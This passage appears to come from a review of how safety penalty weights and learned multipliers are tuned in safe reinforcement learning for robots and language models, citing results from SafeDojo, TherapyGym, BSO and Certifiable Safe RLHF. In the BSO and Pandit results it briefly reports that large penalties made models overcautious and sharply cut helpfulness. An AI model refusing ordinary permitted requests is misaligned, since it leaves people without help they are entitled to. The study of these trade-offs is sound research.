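SafeVLA scored 46% and 38% on this task, so a starting value of 0.1 would have removed the new method's lead and a starting value of 0.6 would have reversed it. The task is one of the 16 in the main comparison. All the rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 test episodes per setting. With so few episodes, the difference between starting values of 0.2 and 0.3 could easily be chance, but the drop at 0.6 is less likely to be.

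The developers explain that the multiplier's starting value influences much of the run, even though the multiplier adapts, because training lasts only 20 to 100 updates. At the final predicted cost of 0.101, the multiplier λ falls by only about 0.005 per update and would need 40 updates to get from 0.2 to zero. For much of training, the starting multiplier therefore acts like a fixed safety weight. Consistent with this, fixing the multiplier at 0.3 instead of letting it adapt from there lowered success without collision only from 48% to 46%, while task success rose from 60% to 68%. The published tests did not vary the multiplier learning rate or the cost limit.

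### Fixed weights in 2026

Other developers still choose a fixed weight by a small search. *TherapyGym* (2026) reports testing penalties of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1 on a therapy chatbot trained with GRPO. The rate of safety violations was 0.43 without a penalty and 0.13 with the chosen penalty of 0.1. Penalties of 0.2 and 1 often made training unstable. The developers attribute this instability to negative combined rewards, but standard GRPO subtracts the group average, so negative rewards should not be a problem in themselves.

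*BSO* (2026) tests eight penalties from 5 to 50 on a model with half a billion parameters. Only values around 30 made answers noticeably safer without much loss of helpfulness. Lower values did little for safety, and higher ones made the model overcautious without making it safer.

*Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) varied the weight on helpfulness instead. A weight of 0.1 gave the best scores for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The developers think a heavier weight disrupted the model's learned pattern of first refusing a harmful request and then explaining why. As in SafeLife, a poor weight can worsen performance on both goals by impairing learning.

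The chosen penalties of 0.1 and 30 multiply different quantities in different training objectives, so neither is a useful starting point for tuning the other.

### When the cost is a model's opinion

A limit of −3 on a cost model's average score is harder to interpret than a limit on contacts per episode, and its effect on safety depends on the model's accuracy. In SafeDojo's tests, the predicted cost ended at half its limit, yet the robot still hit an obstacle in 28% of episodes on the task used for the sweep.

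The cost models in Safe RLHF (2023) correctly classified 85% to 96% of test answers as safe or unsafe. But Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) report in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that, on 1,000 examples from the Safe RLHF test data, the cost model recognised all 534 unsafe answers but also marked 422 of the 466 safe ones as unsafe. They attribute these errors to its training on comparisons, which can raise the cost of a safe answer merely because another answer is safer. They were promoting a competing model, and a different version or threshold might explain part of the gap between the two results. If a cost model does mark safe answers as unsafe, though, a learned multiplier may keep rising after the language model has become safe.

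Pandit and colleagues replaced both the cost model and the multiplier. Their fixed penalty applies only when average cost exceeds the limit, like the exact penalty in USL. Human evaluators judged the answers from all four combinations:

| Cost model | Safety weight | Safe answers | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | learned multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | fixed exact penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
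| new | learned multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| new | fixed exact penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

Changing the cost model alone made more difference than changing the penalty alone. The exact penalty still needed tuning. At values between 3 and 10, many answers to prompts designed to defeat the safeguards remained unsafe. At 30, every answer met the safety threshold, but helpfulness fell sharply. In theory, raising an exact penalty beyond the required level does no harm, but Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that the right value depends on the task.

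### Whether any setting transfers

There is less evidence here than for simulated robots, where Spoor and colleagues trained ten seeds at each of 25 weights. Girgis and colleagues used five seeds in their gridworld but give only single figures for driving and mathematics. They report using 15,000 hours on A100 graphics processors. The main results for SafeDojo are also single figures, without a spread across training runs.

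None of these studies tuned a safety weight, starting multiplier or multiplier learning rate on one model or dataset and then swept it again on another. Separate normalisation helped at three model sizes in the mathematics results, but it is a choice of method rather than a tuned value, and all three models came from the same family. SafeDojo provides a limited test across tasks, because it chose the starting multiplier on one task and trained on four groups of tasks. Its rate of success without collision was 17 percentage points higher than SafeVLA's in the group that contained the tuning task, and 14 points higher, 3 points higher and 1 point lower in the other three.

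A designer can calculate λ in advance for each new model by sampling and scoring its answers, so λ does not need to transfer from one model to another. Huang and colleagues tested this method on one model, one dataset and one safety constraint.
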